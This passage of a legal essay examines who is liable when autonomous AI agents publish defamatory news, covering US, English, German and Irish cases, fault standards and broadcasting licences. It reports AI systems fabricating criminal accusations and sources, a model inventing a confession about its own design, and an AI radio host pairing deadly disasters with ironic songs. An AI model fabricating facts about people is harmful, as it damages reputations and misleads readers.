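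The engineer could argue that the sentences came from OpenAI or whichever company runs the underlying model, and that Section 230 protects users of online services, including the engineer, as well as providers. But the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a second contributor doesn't rule out the engineer. The model company could also argue that the engineer supplied the information through the prompts. If both arguments succeeded, the article would have two contributors and, strangely, no content provider.

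Lawyers also defend AI systems as neutral tools. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues for applying Section 230 to generative AI. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court found Twitter not liable for recommending Islamic State content to its users. But the court decided that case under an anti-terrorism law, not Section 230. Twitter was also recommending posts that other people had written, whereas a model that writes the accusation against the pharmacist creates the content itself.

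The argument for immunity is strongest when an agent republishes an article unchanged, but even then it may fail. In *Frazier v. Chabot*, discussed in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026), a court held on a limited record that a person who had republished an article had not established immunity as a matter of law. Goldman, a law professor, criticised the court's reasoning, particularly its distinction between passively permitting publication and shaping content. If his broader view of the immunity is right, an agent that copies a libel word for word could be better protected against a defamation claim than one that rewrites it, though the copying would invite a copyright claim.

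The closest recent ruling on AI-written text concerns advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over fraudulent Facebook and Instagram ads for a Chinese stock, alleging that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the text and images. In March 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Seeborg accepted the tool needed the scammers' inspiration but found that the "language is still the creation of Meta". The same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, brought by people whose likenesses scammers had used in fake investment endorsements. Those plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, not that its tools had helped write them.

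The engineer is in a weaker position than Meta. Meta could point to advertisers who supplied the fraudulent message, but nobody outside the engineer's site asked for a story about the pharmacist. Still, *Bouck* is a modest precedent because the ruling came from a trial court and did not involve defamation. Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true, and in June dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the claims.

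Lawyers tend to agree with Seeborg. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. A source interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought it "almost certainly" does not, but acknowledged that the courts had not settled the question. Character.AI did not plead Section 230 in a suit over its chatbot, and Google did not raise it when asking the Delaware court to dismiss Robby Starbuck's claim. This suggests that the companies also doubt it applies, though they may have had tactical reasons for leaving it out. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed explicitly excluding generative AI from the law, which would have removed the doubt.

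### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The Dissent, in San Francisco, therefore could not defend a libel case under California law by arguing that its two agent editors had acted autonomously.

AB 316 does not make operators automatically liable. A defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that another person or company was at fault. An operator and a model developer could still blame each other, but neither could blame the software. The statute also does not change the other elements of defamation, including any fault the claimant must prove. If Section 230 did protect an outlet, that federal law would override AB 316.

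Judges were already sceptical of the excuse that no human had reviewed the material. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg thought even a cursory look would have shown the ad to be suspicious, and Meta replied that its ad review was automated. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman found Seeborg's response superficial because so much screening is now automated, and he thought a court should explain when delegating it to software deserves condemnation. His criticism is fair for a ruling about what Meta knew, but it has less force on the question of who published an article, because publishing something does not require knowing that it is false.

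A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a misrepresentation case, and held the airline liable. A chatbot had given a customer wrong fare information, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's rule may therefore change fewer outcomes than its wording implies, but it saves claimants from arguing the point each time.

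### Germany: statements that a company makes its own

German courts have ruled directly on false statements by AI. The first case began on August 6, 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. Grok included the campaign group Campact and wrote that a high share of its money came from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

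The Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg, 2025) ordered xAI in September 2025 not to repeat the claim. Each violation could cost the company up to €250,000. The court held that AI authorship did not make the statement lawful. The court also found that users would not discount it as a machine's guess, because Grok described its statements as based on facts. It briefly explained that xAI was responsible because it operated the account and, by presenting the statements there, had at least made them its own.

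The order carries limited weight. The court issued it as a preliminary injunction without an oral hearing, valued the dispute at only €10,000, and gave two sentences of reasoning on responsibility. xAI offered no evidence that the claim about Campact was true. It is unclear whether the order became final.

A Munich court gave much fuller reasons in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the summary produced by a search that Google's autocomplete had suggested, which combined one company's name with the German word for "scam". The summary began with "yes" and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. It had apparently mixed up the publishers with other businesses. One of its cited sources, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

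LG München I (2026) granted most of the injunction against Google in May. The court treated the AI summary as Google's own statement because it organised and evaluated the search results in new wording and contained accusations that none of the linked pages had made. Google had also introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. The court therefore rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information and should have to act only after learning of an obvious violation, and refused it the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's content.

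Google also pointed out that readers could check the links. The court compared them with people who read only a newspaper's front page. It reasoned that whoever publishes a statement that is complete in itself is liable for it, even if further reading would correct it. The court was also concerned that nobody would be responsible if Google was not, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusations.

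The court said that a duty to check a particular statement might arise only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained and Google had not compared the summary with its sources. The operator of an autonomous site could try to argue that it had no duty to check an article before receiving a complaint. That argument would fail if the operator ignored complaints, as BNN did with the letters from Dave Fanning's lawyers.

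The Hamburg reasoning is more useful than the Munich reasoning to a claimant suing a news operator. xAI and Google each built the AI and presented its output to the public, so neither case separated those two roles. The engineer rents a model and has no influence over how it works internally, which weakens the comparison with Google. But the engineer presents the article on their own site, just as xAI presented Grok's post on its account. The article looks even more like the outlet's own statement because the outlet calls it news and publishes it without anyone having asked a question. Disclosing that AI wrote it would probably not change that, since the summary in the Munich case also carried an AI label.

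Both rulings granted injunctions, and the Munich court noted that this kind of liability does not depend on fault. The pharmacist could therefore stop the engineer from repeating the story without proving carelessness, though damages are harder to get.

### Dave Fanning against BNN and Microsoft

The Irish case involves a news outlet and a distributor, and both may have used automation. The facts are unusually bad for the defendants because, according to the Irish public media organisation RTÉ, the October 2023 story that carried Fanning's photograph was about a broadcaster accused of sexual activity with a child under 12. A court later acquitted the accused man, whose identity remains protected.

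That protection probably explains the error. The original article did not name the accused. The New York Times' *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (2024), a reprint of Hill and Hsu's investigation, suggests that BNN's software paired the text with a picture of a "prominent Irish broadcaster". A human picture editor would have known not to illustrate an article about an unnamed defendant with a photograph of a named celebrity. However, this explanation was still only a suspicion when Fanning's case began.

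The High Court first considered the case in January 2024. Fanning's barrister called it "the new frontier of libel law", according to The Irish Times' *RTÉ’s Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024). Mr Justice Cian Ferriter said it would be "quite a shocking state of affairs" if faulty AI aggregation was the cause, but stressed that he was not expressing a view on the matter.

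Fanning needed permission to serve the claim on BNN outside Ireland, and his solicitor first had to work out what kind of entity BNN was. BNN's site gave a Hong Kong address, but the solicitor found no entry for it in Hong Kong's companies register. Another website listed BNN as a non-governmental organisation, which might explain the missing entry. BNN had not answered an email asking for its registered office. Ferriter allowed service at the Hong Kong address.

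Microsoft's Irish subsidiary accepted that it was responsible for MSN articles available in Ireland, but indicated that it would defend itself as an intermediary under the EU's e-commerce directive, which protects companies that store other people's information without knowing it is unlawful. Fanning also wanted to sue the American parent. His barrister said the court needed to understand who writes and selects MSN's content. Ferriter saw no initial evidence that the parent had published the article separately, and adjourned that part of the application for a week.

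In Microsoft's favour, it did not write the story, and the article disappeared the day after publication, once Fanning's solicitor had contacted the company. But Microsoft licensed BNN's articles, republished them on its own portal, MSN, and split the advertising revenue. It told The New York Times that automated systems and human reviewers together curated MSN. If software alone selected the Fanning story, Microsoft would be in much the same position as the engineer, because it built a system that chose an article nobody had read. An intermediary defence should be harder to sustain for a company that picks stories for its front page than for one that rents out server space.

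No judgment or settlement in the case appears to have become public in almost three years. Michael O'Doherty, a barrister who spoke at a seminar reported by the Law Society of Ireland, called identifying the publisher of AI-generated text "the million-dollar question" and said that the Irish courts had not yet decided how to divide liability between AI providers and users. Ireland has a defence of innocent publication, but O'Doherty expected it to be of limited use to a platform that generates its own content. BNN would fit that description better than Microsoft.

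### One article, three possible defendants

Suppose a large news portal republishes the engineer's story about the pharmacist. The pharmacist could sue the engineer, the portal or the company that developed the language model. The table shows how each claim might fare if a court follows the reasoning above.

| Defendant | England | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the site | Publisher if the site is a business, and probably editor if it is a hobby | Section 230 is unlikely to protect text that its agent composed | Likely to answer for the story as its own statement |
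| Model developer | Probably not an editor or commercial publisher of the story, but might count as author | Section 230 is doubtful, but the developer can deny publishing the story | Unclear where another company presents the text |
| Portal | Probably a publisher if it selects articles and issues them under its own brand | Strong protection if it leaves the text unchanged | May have hosting protection, depending on how active its role is |

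The portal's legal position varies most between countries. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), an American court held that Section 230 protected AOL from liability for a gossip column it had paid for and promoted. Microsoft's licensing deal with BNN was similar, so Fanning would probably have had no case against Microsoft under American law. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that claims treating an online service as a publisher still face strong Section 230 defences, although some claims about product design have overcome them.

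The developer is the hardest party to classify. Its model wrote the accusation and it has plenty of money, so it is an attractive defendant. But it sent the text to the engineer's software, and possibly no human read it before the site published it. On a strict view, the developer communicated nothing to a third party. The pharmacist could answer that a company selling text to automated publishers knows people will read it. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists publication among the questions raised by an earlier American case over a false answer from ChatGPT. In that case, a journalist received the text directly from the chatbot, so the developer's connection with its reader was closer than it would be here.

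In all three countries, the operator is easier to treat as the publisher than the developer or the portal, and is usually the easiest for a court to order to take the story down. Suing the developer or the portal makes more sense if the operator has vanished or has no money. In the United States, though, a pharmacist who sues the right defendant must still prove some degree of fault, and the engineer can truthfully say they had never heard of the pharmacist.

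## How can fault be proved when no person knew what was published?

In the United States, the pharmacist could prove that the engineer's site published a false accusation and still lose, because the First Amendment also requires proof of fault. Under a line of Supreme Court cases that began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, the degree of fault depends on who is suing. A private person such as the pharmacist must generally show negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. If the site had accused the town's mayor, the mayor would have to show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Celebrities and other public figures must also show actual malice.

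Unlike negligence, actual malice is a state of mind, though it does not require spite. A court can find someone negligent for what they failed to do while asleep. But recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth of the publication, as the Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), and the engineer had none because they had never thought about the story. The claimant must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

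In August 2026, according to The Game Nashville's *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player* (2026), an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million against the New York Times for wrongly reporting that a college basketball player was at the scene of a fatal shooting. In a case like that against a conventional newspaper, lawyers can ask the reporter who the source was and what the editor wanted to know before publication. *Libel by Algorithm?* (2019), by Lewis, Sanders and Carmody, warned that fault would be hard to determine in automated journalism, which then mostly meant software that turned data into short reports. It also warned that news organisations might be unable to use the defences Google uses for its search results.

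### England: a defence that needs a belief

In England the engineer is liable without fault, and their state of mind matters only to some of the defences. The most important defence for journalism, section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013, protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest, so a newspaper can win even if it got the story wrong. The court asks whether the defendant actually held that belief and, if so, whether it was reasonable.

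The engineer held no belief about the pharmacist story. They could argue that they believed in the public value of an automatic service covering local crime, and that this belief extended to every article. But section 4 refers to "publishing the statement complained of", which suggests that the belief must be about the particular statement. Even if a court accepted a general belief, the engineer would have to show that it was reasonable when the software sometimes invents facts and nobody checks its articles.

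Reading the story later would not help much. In *Banks v Cadwalladr* (2022), a case about a journalist's TED talk, the High Court found that the public-interest defence covered the talk at first but lapsed when circumstances changed while the talk was still online. An engineer who reads an article only because its subject has complained would need to investigate before they could reasonably believe that leaving it up was in the public interest.

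If English law applied to RuntimeWire, Ryan Merket could use the defence for a story that the software had rated risky and he had read before publication, but he would struggle to use it for one that the software had rated routine and published immediately.

Opinion pieces raise a similar problem. The defence of honest opinion, in section 3 of the act, fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. Emilio Salmeri has not read the daily editorial that Redazione Zero's AI editor writes, and the software presumably has no opinions. A separate rule covers opinions by another author, but it also assumes the author can hold one.

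In England, the defendant has to prove a belief, whereas in the United States, a public figure who sues has to prove the defendant's knowledge or doubt. Neither can do so if nobody read the article, so the engineer would probably lose to the mayor in England and win in the United States.

### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI* appears to be the only American AI defamation case in which a court has ruled on fault after both sides gathered evidence. In 2023 a journalist repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had defrauded the foundation and embezzled its money. The ABA Journal reported that the journalist had seen disclaimers warning that ChatGPT could be wrong. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, ChatGPT generated more details of the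 accusation when he asked for them.

Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that she found a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. She also found neither negligence nor actual malice. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Walters admitted the output had not damaged him, and that he could not get punitive damages because Georgia law required him to ask OpenAI for a correction and he never had.

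Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it made mistakes. Judge Cason replied that this would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because no amount of care could satisfy it (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog). She treated Walters as a public figure, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output was probably false.

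Most of this would not help the engineer. The accusation against Walters reached one sceptical person who had asked for it and had been warned, while the accusation against the pharmacist went to a whole town as news. A site could warn readers that its articles may contain errors, but Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that general disclaimers do not excuse specific false accusations. A newspaper that printed such a warning on its front page would still be liable for the articles beneath it. The warning would also give readers a reason to distrust the site's reporting.

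Cason's reasoning on negligence is more useful to the engineer. Every publisher knows that it makes mistakes, and she rejected the argument that this knowledge is negligent in itself. But she still compared OpenAI's conduct with reasonable care, and an engineer who switched on an agent and never looked at it again would compare badly.

### 300 items a day

Suppose an autonomous outlet publishes 300 items a day, or 109,500 a year, and the operator knows from an audit how often an item contains a seriously false claim about a named person. The table shows what three possible rates would mean, assuming the errors are independent.

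| Items with a seriously false claim | Expected number a year | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 3% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 26% | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,095 | 95% | Almost 100% |

At the middle rate, the outlet seriously wrongs somebody every three or four days. The operator can be practically certain that this will happen within the month, but also 99.9% confident that any given article won't seriously wrong anyone. The test in *St. Amant* applies to the individual article. On that reading, none of the 110 people could show that the operator had serious doubts about the story that harmed them.

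Treating any known error rate as recklessness would close this apparent loophole, but it would go too far. A large newspaper also knows it will eventually defame someone, which is why it buys libel insurance. The error rate alone also doesn't distinguish a careless outlet from a big one, because doubling the output doubles the number of people harmed without changing the rate.

The calculation changes if the errors are concentrated in one kind of story. Suppose that 15 of the 300 daily items accuse a named person of wrongdoing, and that all the seriously false claims are among them. At the middle rate there are 0.3 such claims a day, so each of the 15 items has a 2% chance of containing one. Suppose also that an AI verifier flags three of the 15, and that those three contain two-thirds of the false claims. Each flagged item then has about a 7% chance of containing one. An operator who knows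 this and still lets the software publish flagged items is in a much worse position than one who knows only the overall average.

Even a 7% error rate may be too low to show recklessness. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964) the Supreme Court described the required state of mind as a high degree of awareness of probable falsity, and "probable" ordinarily means more than one chance in 15. No court appears to have set a figure. The clearest case would be an operator that keeps publishing a type of story it knows is wrong about half the time, such as one in which software picks a photograph for a defendant the source did not name. That would be reckless under almost any definition, even if the outlet's overall error rate was low.

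An operator might respond by not measuring anything, which also saves work because rare errors are hard to count. If the operator checked 3,000 items and found three serious errors, the true number could plausibly be from about 23 to 320 a year. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), urged courts to think about the technical design incentives that liability rules create, and a rule that turned every audit into evidence of guilt would discourage audits. American law offers a partial answer in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), where the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can support a finding of actual malice, although merely failing to investigate cannot. The claimant would have to show that the operator skipped the audit because they suspected it would find serious errors.

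### Not reading as negligence

As a private person, the pharmacist does not need any of this and can argue that a reasonable publisher would have had someone read the story before accusing a named person of a crime.

American judges often analyse negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a defendant must take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. In the example, a reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each of the day's 15 accusations would work five hours a day, which would cost $73,000 a year at an illustrative $40 an hour. If the reviewer caught only half of the 110 false claims, the outlet would pay about $1,330 for each person spared, which is little compared with the harm of being falsely called a thief. Reviewing all 300 daily items would cost $1.46 million a year, or about $26,700 per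 person spared, and a court might well consider that unreasonable for a small site.

A site that cannot afford $73,000 could stop publishing accusations. Redazione Zero bans crime and court reporting and loses nothing except readers. Because this precaution is so cheap, other operators will find it harder to argue that they could not have done more.

The engineer could object that AI verifiers compare a draft with its sources better than a tired person does. They may, and an operator with a good automated check could fairly argue that it amounts to reasonable care. But courts often judge negligence by what others in the trade do, and human review is still the custom. In *The AI Newsroom*, even Frazier, who wants news organisations to rebuild their operations around AI, calls human oversight the cornerstone of the new workflow.

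The pharmacist would also have to show that a review would have made a difference. A review would clearly have caught Hoodline's murder accusation against a district attorney, and identity errors are often as easy to catch. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* gives the hypothetical example of an article about a college football player that attributes to him the arrest of another player with the same name. Other errors are harder to spot. In 2026 Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI summaries of a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a court had found that Grybniak sold unregistered securities, but the summaries allegedly said it had found fraud. Volokh noted that newspapers often face the same type of claim. A reviewer who knew nothing about securities law could easily have let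 such an error through.

An outlet that rewrites other sites' stories might argue that it was entitled to rely on them. Many American courts do not consider a newspaper negligent for republishing a reputable news agency's story without checking it again, unless something looks wrong. The rule depends on the agency's reporters and editors having checked the story. It might cover an agency report that the agent copies unchanged, but not errors that the agent adds while paraphrasing.

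*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may show how negligence works for a claimant with real losses. Late in 2024, sales staff at the Minnesota solar company noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had sued Wolf River. The company sued Google in March 2025, and a letter served with the complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

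Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that it had asked too late, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. The case therefore belongs in Minnesota's state courts, and no ruling on fault appears to have followed. The court will probably treat Wolf River as a private claimant, in which case Wolf River will not have to prove what anyone at Google knew. Its evidence of harm is also much better than Walters's, because customers believed the summary and acted on it. The pharmacist would be in a similar position if regular customers went elsewhere. Google can argue that it offered a summary with links for readers to check, but that argument is harder to make for a site that presents the story as its own reporting.

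Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private claimant who proves only negligence in a story of public concern can recover damages for actual injury, including humiliation. To recover punitive damages, or damages that the court presumes without proof of injury, even a private claimant like the pharmacist would need to prove actual malice.

### After a complaint

A complaint can tell a person what no one knew at publication. If the mayor writes to the engineer with proof that a story is false, and the engineer reads the letter but lets the agent repeat the story, the engineer does so with reason to doubt it. Volokh made this argument about chatbots in *Large Libel Models?*, and Robby Starbuck's lawsuits are beginning to test it.

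Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Meta in April 2025 after its AI generated text claiming that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. He was in Tennessee that day. He asked for more than $5 million, according to Fortune. The two sides settled in August without a ruling on fault, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on AI bias.

Starbuck's case against Google is still going. He alleges that Google's AI invented a criminal record, an ex-wife and accusations of sexual assault, among other things. He had complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received his letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements at issue in the lawsuit date from August 14, 2025 or later. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) pointed out that continuing to publish after such notice might be enough to show actual malice.

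In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. She found it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods, reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and prompted no correction. She distinguished *Walters* because Walters had not warned OpenAI and because Cason had ruled on evidence. But to survive dismissal in Delaware, a claim need only be possible, not probable, and neither side had given Adams the letters. The ruling lets Starbuck look for evidence of actual malice but does not establish that he has any.

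A second case against Google involves repeated complaints. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says he first complained in May 2025, after Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. A federal judge in Illinois allowed part of his case to proceed in September 2026, treating him as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint of October 14 alleges that Google privately apologised for the error, and that an Overview again described him as having a life sentence in June 2026. If Keene can prove this, it is good evidence that Google knew the description was false. His complaint also covers newer statements, including one that called him a former "drug-dealing kingpin". Google could reasonably reply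 that a complaint about a false murder conviction gave it no notice of a problem with that statement.

Google argues in Keene's case that disclaimers stop its Overviews from being statements of fact. A news outlet would struggle to make that argument about its articles. Starbuck also had to argue over whether anyone else had seen the statements, whereas a decision that Adams cited presumes that people read an article in a circulated periodical.

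News outlets have one advantage over chatbots, though. A chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so every repetition after a complaint is a new publication, and the publisher's state of mind is judged anew. Under the single-publication rule that most American states follow, an article generally counts as published once, when it first appears, however long it stays online. If the engineer ignores the mayor's letter but the agent never touches the article again, the letter may arrive too late to prove actual malice. Adams noted that courts have sometimes inferred malice from a refusal to retract, but a refusal is only indirect evidence of what someone thought on the day of publication.

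However, an autonomous outlet usually revisits its articles after publishing them. Its agent may rewrite a story when new material arrives, translate it, or repost it on social media. In *Nunes v. Lizza* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a journalist's tweet linking to an old article, because the subject had by then sued over the article. The tweet plausibly supported a claim of actual malice, though the original article did not. The defendants later won. An agent that automatically promotes popular old stories could expose its operator to the same kind of claim, even if no person chose to repost them.

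People also complain to news sites to get true stories removed, and American courts do not treat a bare denial as proof that the publisher knew the story was false. If they did, a corrupt mayor could stop a true story just by denying it. A complaint needs to contain something that would give an honest reader serious doubts about the story, such as a court record or proof that the accused person was elsewhere.

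A complaint also gives the operator knowledge only if a person reads it. If an agent handles the outlet's email and rejects the mayor's complaint, the engineer still knows nothing. Salmeri decides on complaints himself, so he can learn from them what was published, while an operator with an automated inbox cannot. Unfortunately, this makes fault harder to prove against operators who automate their inboxes, and the most promising response is again to argue deliberate avoidance.

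### Whose state of mind?

Attributing the agent's processing to the company that runs it would be simpler. Companies already answer for what their employees know. If a reporter invents a story, the newspaper can be liable for actual malice even if its owner didn't know the story was invented.

The difficulty is that an agent, unlike the reporter, may have no state of mind to attribute. In *Sullivan*, the New York Times had printed an advertisement containing errors that articles in its own files would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that having those articles on file did not show that the Times knew the advertisement was false, because the knowledge had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for publishing it. Adams applied the same rule to Google. On this reasoning, the engineer would not know that the story was false merely because the agent's database contained the court record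 that clears the mayor.

For a one-person site, the rule clearly applies to the engineer. Adams found it harder to apply to Google, where many people build and manage the AI, and she declined to assume that the legal department was the wrong place to send a complaint. Claims Journal (2026) reported that less than two weeks before her ruling, Delaware officials had announced a plan to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. If such a firm published news, a claimant might have no person to attribute the knowledge to.

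In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should judge the people and companies that design and use AI by what they should have done to reduce the risk, rather than look for intent in the software. Under this objective standard, an operator would not gain protection merely by replacing a reporter with a program. California's AB 316 has a similar aim, but it only bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously. A public figure who sues must still prove the defendant's state of mind.

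Their approach works well for negligence, which is already an objective standard. Applying it to actual malice would require the Supreme Court to change the test. One argument for changing it is that the test exists to stop fear of lawsuits from silencing people, and a program doesn't feel fear. The Munich court that ruled against Google this year went further, according to Security Management, and held that AI Overviews have no free-speech protection because an algorithm produced them. Google said it would appeal. An American court would find that harder to accept about a news site, because fear of lawsuits can still silence the operator who pays for the articles and publishes them.

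Suppose an automated verifier attaches the note "no source supports this allegation" to an article, and the system publishes the article anyway. The note would be excellent evidence of serious doubt if a human fact-checker had written it, but coming from software it shows only what the program produced, and some verifiers flag almost everything. It becomes much more damaging if the operator read it or had set the system to publish articles with that warning, because a person then made a decision that a court can examine. The Wire by Acutus published all 42 articles that its AI reviewer had marked as needing revision. If any of them defamed someone, the person who clicked past the warnings would have to explain that decision.

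Starbuck says that Google's AI generated a statement to him that it had a deliberate, engineered bias against people whom Google's executives disliked. Before any evidence was available, Adams declined to rule out that the AI could examine its own design and that the statement was accurate. This is generous to Starbuck. A language model can make up a confession as easily as it can make up facts about a person, such as an ex-wife, and he is suing because its statements about him are unreliable.

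Fabrication used to be good evidence of actual malice, because a person who makes up a source knows it is made up. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI invented its sources, and Adams treated that allegation as support for Starbuck's claim. But a model can invent a source without anyone knowing, so the inference now holds only if a person saw the invention or had reason to expect it.

### Judging the system as a product

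A claimant could instead argue that the outlet's software was badly designed, regardless of what anyone thought. Product liability cases often depend on whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, and such designs are easy to describe for a news agent. Volokh suggested in *Large Libel Models?* that AI companies could have their software check that quotations exist. An operator could also make the agent confirm a suspect's identity in a second source, or hold every accusation until a person approves it.

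This fits an autonomous outlet better than a chatbot. OpenAI has to serve people who ask about anything, including fiction, but the engineer's system has one job and the engineer chose every step. The claimant can point to a specific missing check and ask what it would have cost to add. In discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, the claimant would get the prompts and settings, which are likely to be more informative than the engineer's memory.

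Even if a plaintiff calls the article a product, the Constitution requires proof of fault. American courts have been reluctant to apply strict product liability to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. Strict liability for a defamatory news story would also conflict with *Gertz*, which forbids liability without fault. A plaintiff can still claim negligent design. This helps the pharmacist, who can list the missing safeguards instead of making a vague complaint about carelessness. It does little for the mayor, because bad design is not evidence that the system's owner knew the story was false or doubted it.

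Whether a claimant counts as a public figure can therefore decide the case. It may matter in a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case, which *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) described in November as a test of AI-generated content. No ruling on fault appears to have been issued yet. In *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* (1967), a leading precedent on public figures that also came from college sports, the Supreme Court treated the University of Georgia's athletic director, a former football coach, as a public figure. He still won, because the *Saturday Evening Post* had accused him of fixing a game on the word of a man who was on probation over bad cheques, and its staff had not looked at the man's notes. They knew who their source was and had reason to doubt him. If an agent had found the same man's story online and published it within minutes, Butts would have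 had no editors to question.

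## Can a station run by an AI agent hold a broadcasting licence?

Defamation law deals with a false story after it appears. A radio or television station also needs a licence before it can broadcast, and the regulator that grants the licence can revoke it. If the engineer wanted to put the local news agent on FM radio, someone would have to apply for a licence.

In the US, the UK and Germany, only people and legal entities such as companies can hold a broadcasting licence, so an AI agent could not apply for one itself. But a licensee may be able to leave the whole schedule to an agent, because the rules mostly concern who controls a station and what it broadcasts, not whether a human makes the programmes.

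### Who needs a licence

A broadcasting licence normally lets its holder use a frequency and provide a programme service on it. Governments started licensing stations because two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, and they attached conditions about ownership and content. Online streams don't interfere with one another, so an internet-only radio station needs no licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the US or from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. K-BOT, for example, streams music around the clock with AI presenters. It still needs the right to play the songs, and it uses music released under Creative Commons licences.

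The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive covers online video channels but not radio. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty treats a scheduled live stream as broadcasting even if it exists only online, but the stream needs no licence if it has little significance for public opinion or averages fewer than 20,000 simultaneous users. A small AI radio station could therefore operate online in all three countries without seeking permission.

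### Six months of Andon FM

The most detailed public test of unattended radio took place online. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that has let AI agents run a shop, a café and vending machines, set up four stations and gave each to a different company's model. Its account, *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened*, appeared on 13 May 2026, after about half a year of broadcasting. The models running the stations by then were Claude Opus 4.7 (Thinking Frequencies), GPT-5.5 (OpenAIR), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Backlink Broadcast) and Grok 4.3 (Grok and Roll Radio).

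Each station began with $20, enough to buy a few songs, and the same prompt: "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit". The prompt also said that, as far as the model knew, it would broadcast forever. The agents had tools to buy music, plan the schedule, keep the queue playing, answer listeners' calls and reply to posts on X. They could also track the station's money and audience, and search the web for news to talk about.

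The stations failed as businesses. The Gemini agent negotiated the only sponsorship, in which a startup paid $45 for a month of advertising. Hill (2026), writing for the trade site Barrett Media, put the four stations' combined revenue at a few hundred dollars, but the $45 is the only income Andon Labs named. Andon Labs partly blamed its own simple software and later moved the stations to the system it used for its shop and café.

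Gemini's station had the best start, with warm introductions to familiar songs. Within 96 hours, it was pairing historical disasters with ironic music. It described the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, and then played "Timber" by Pitbull and Ke$ha, quoting the line "It's going down". The model's written reasoning shows it chose the song for that line.

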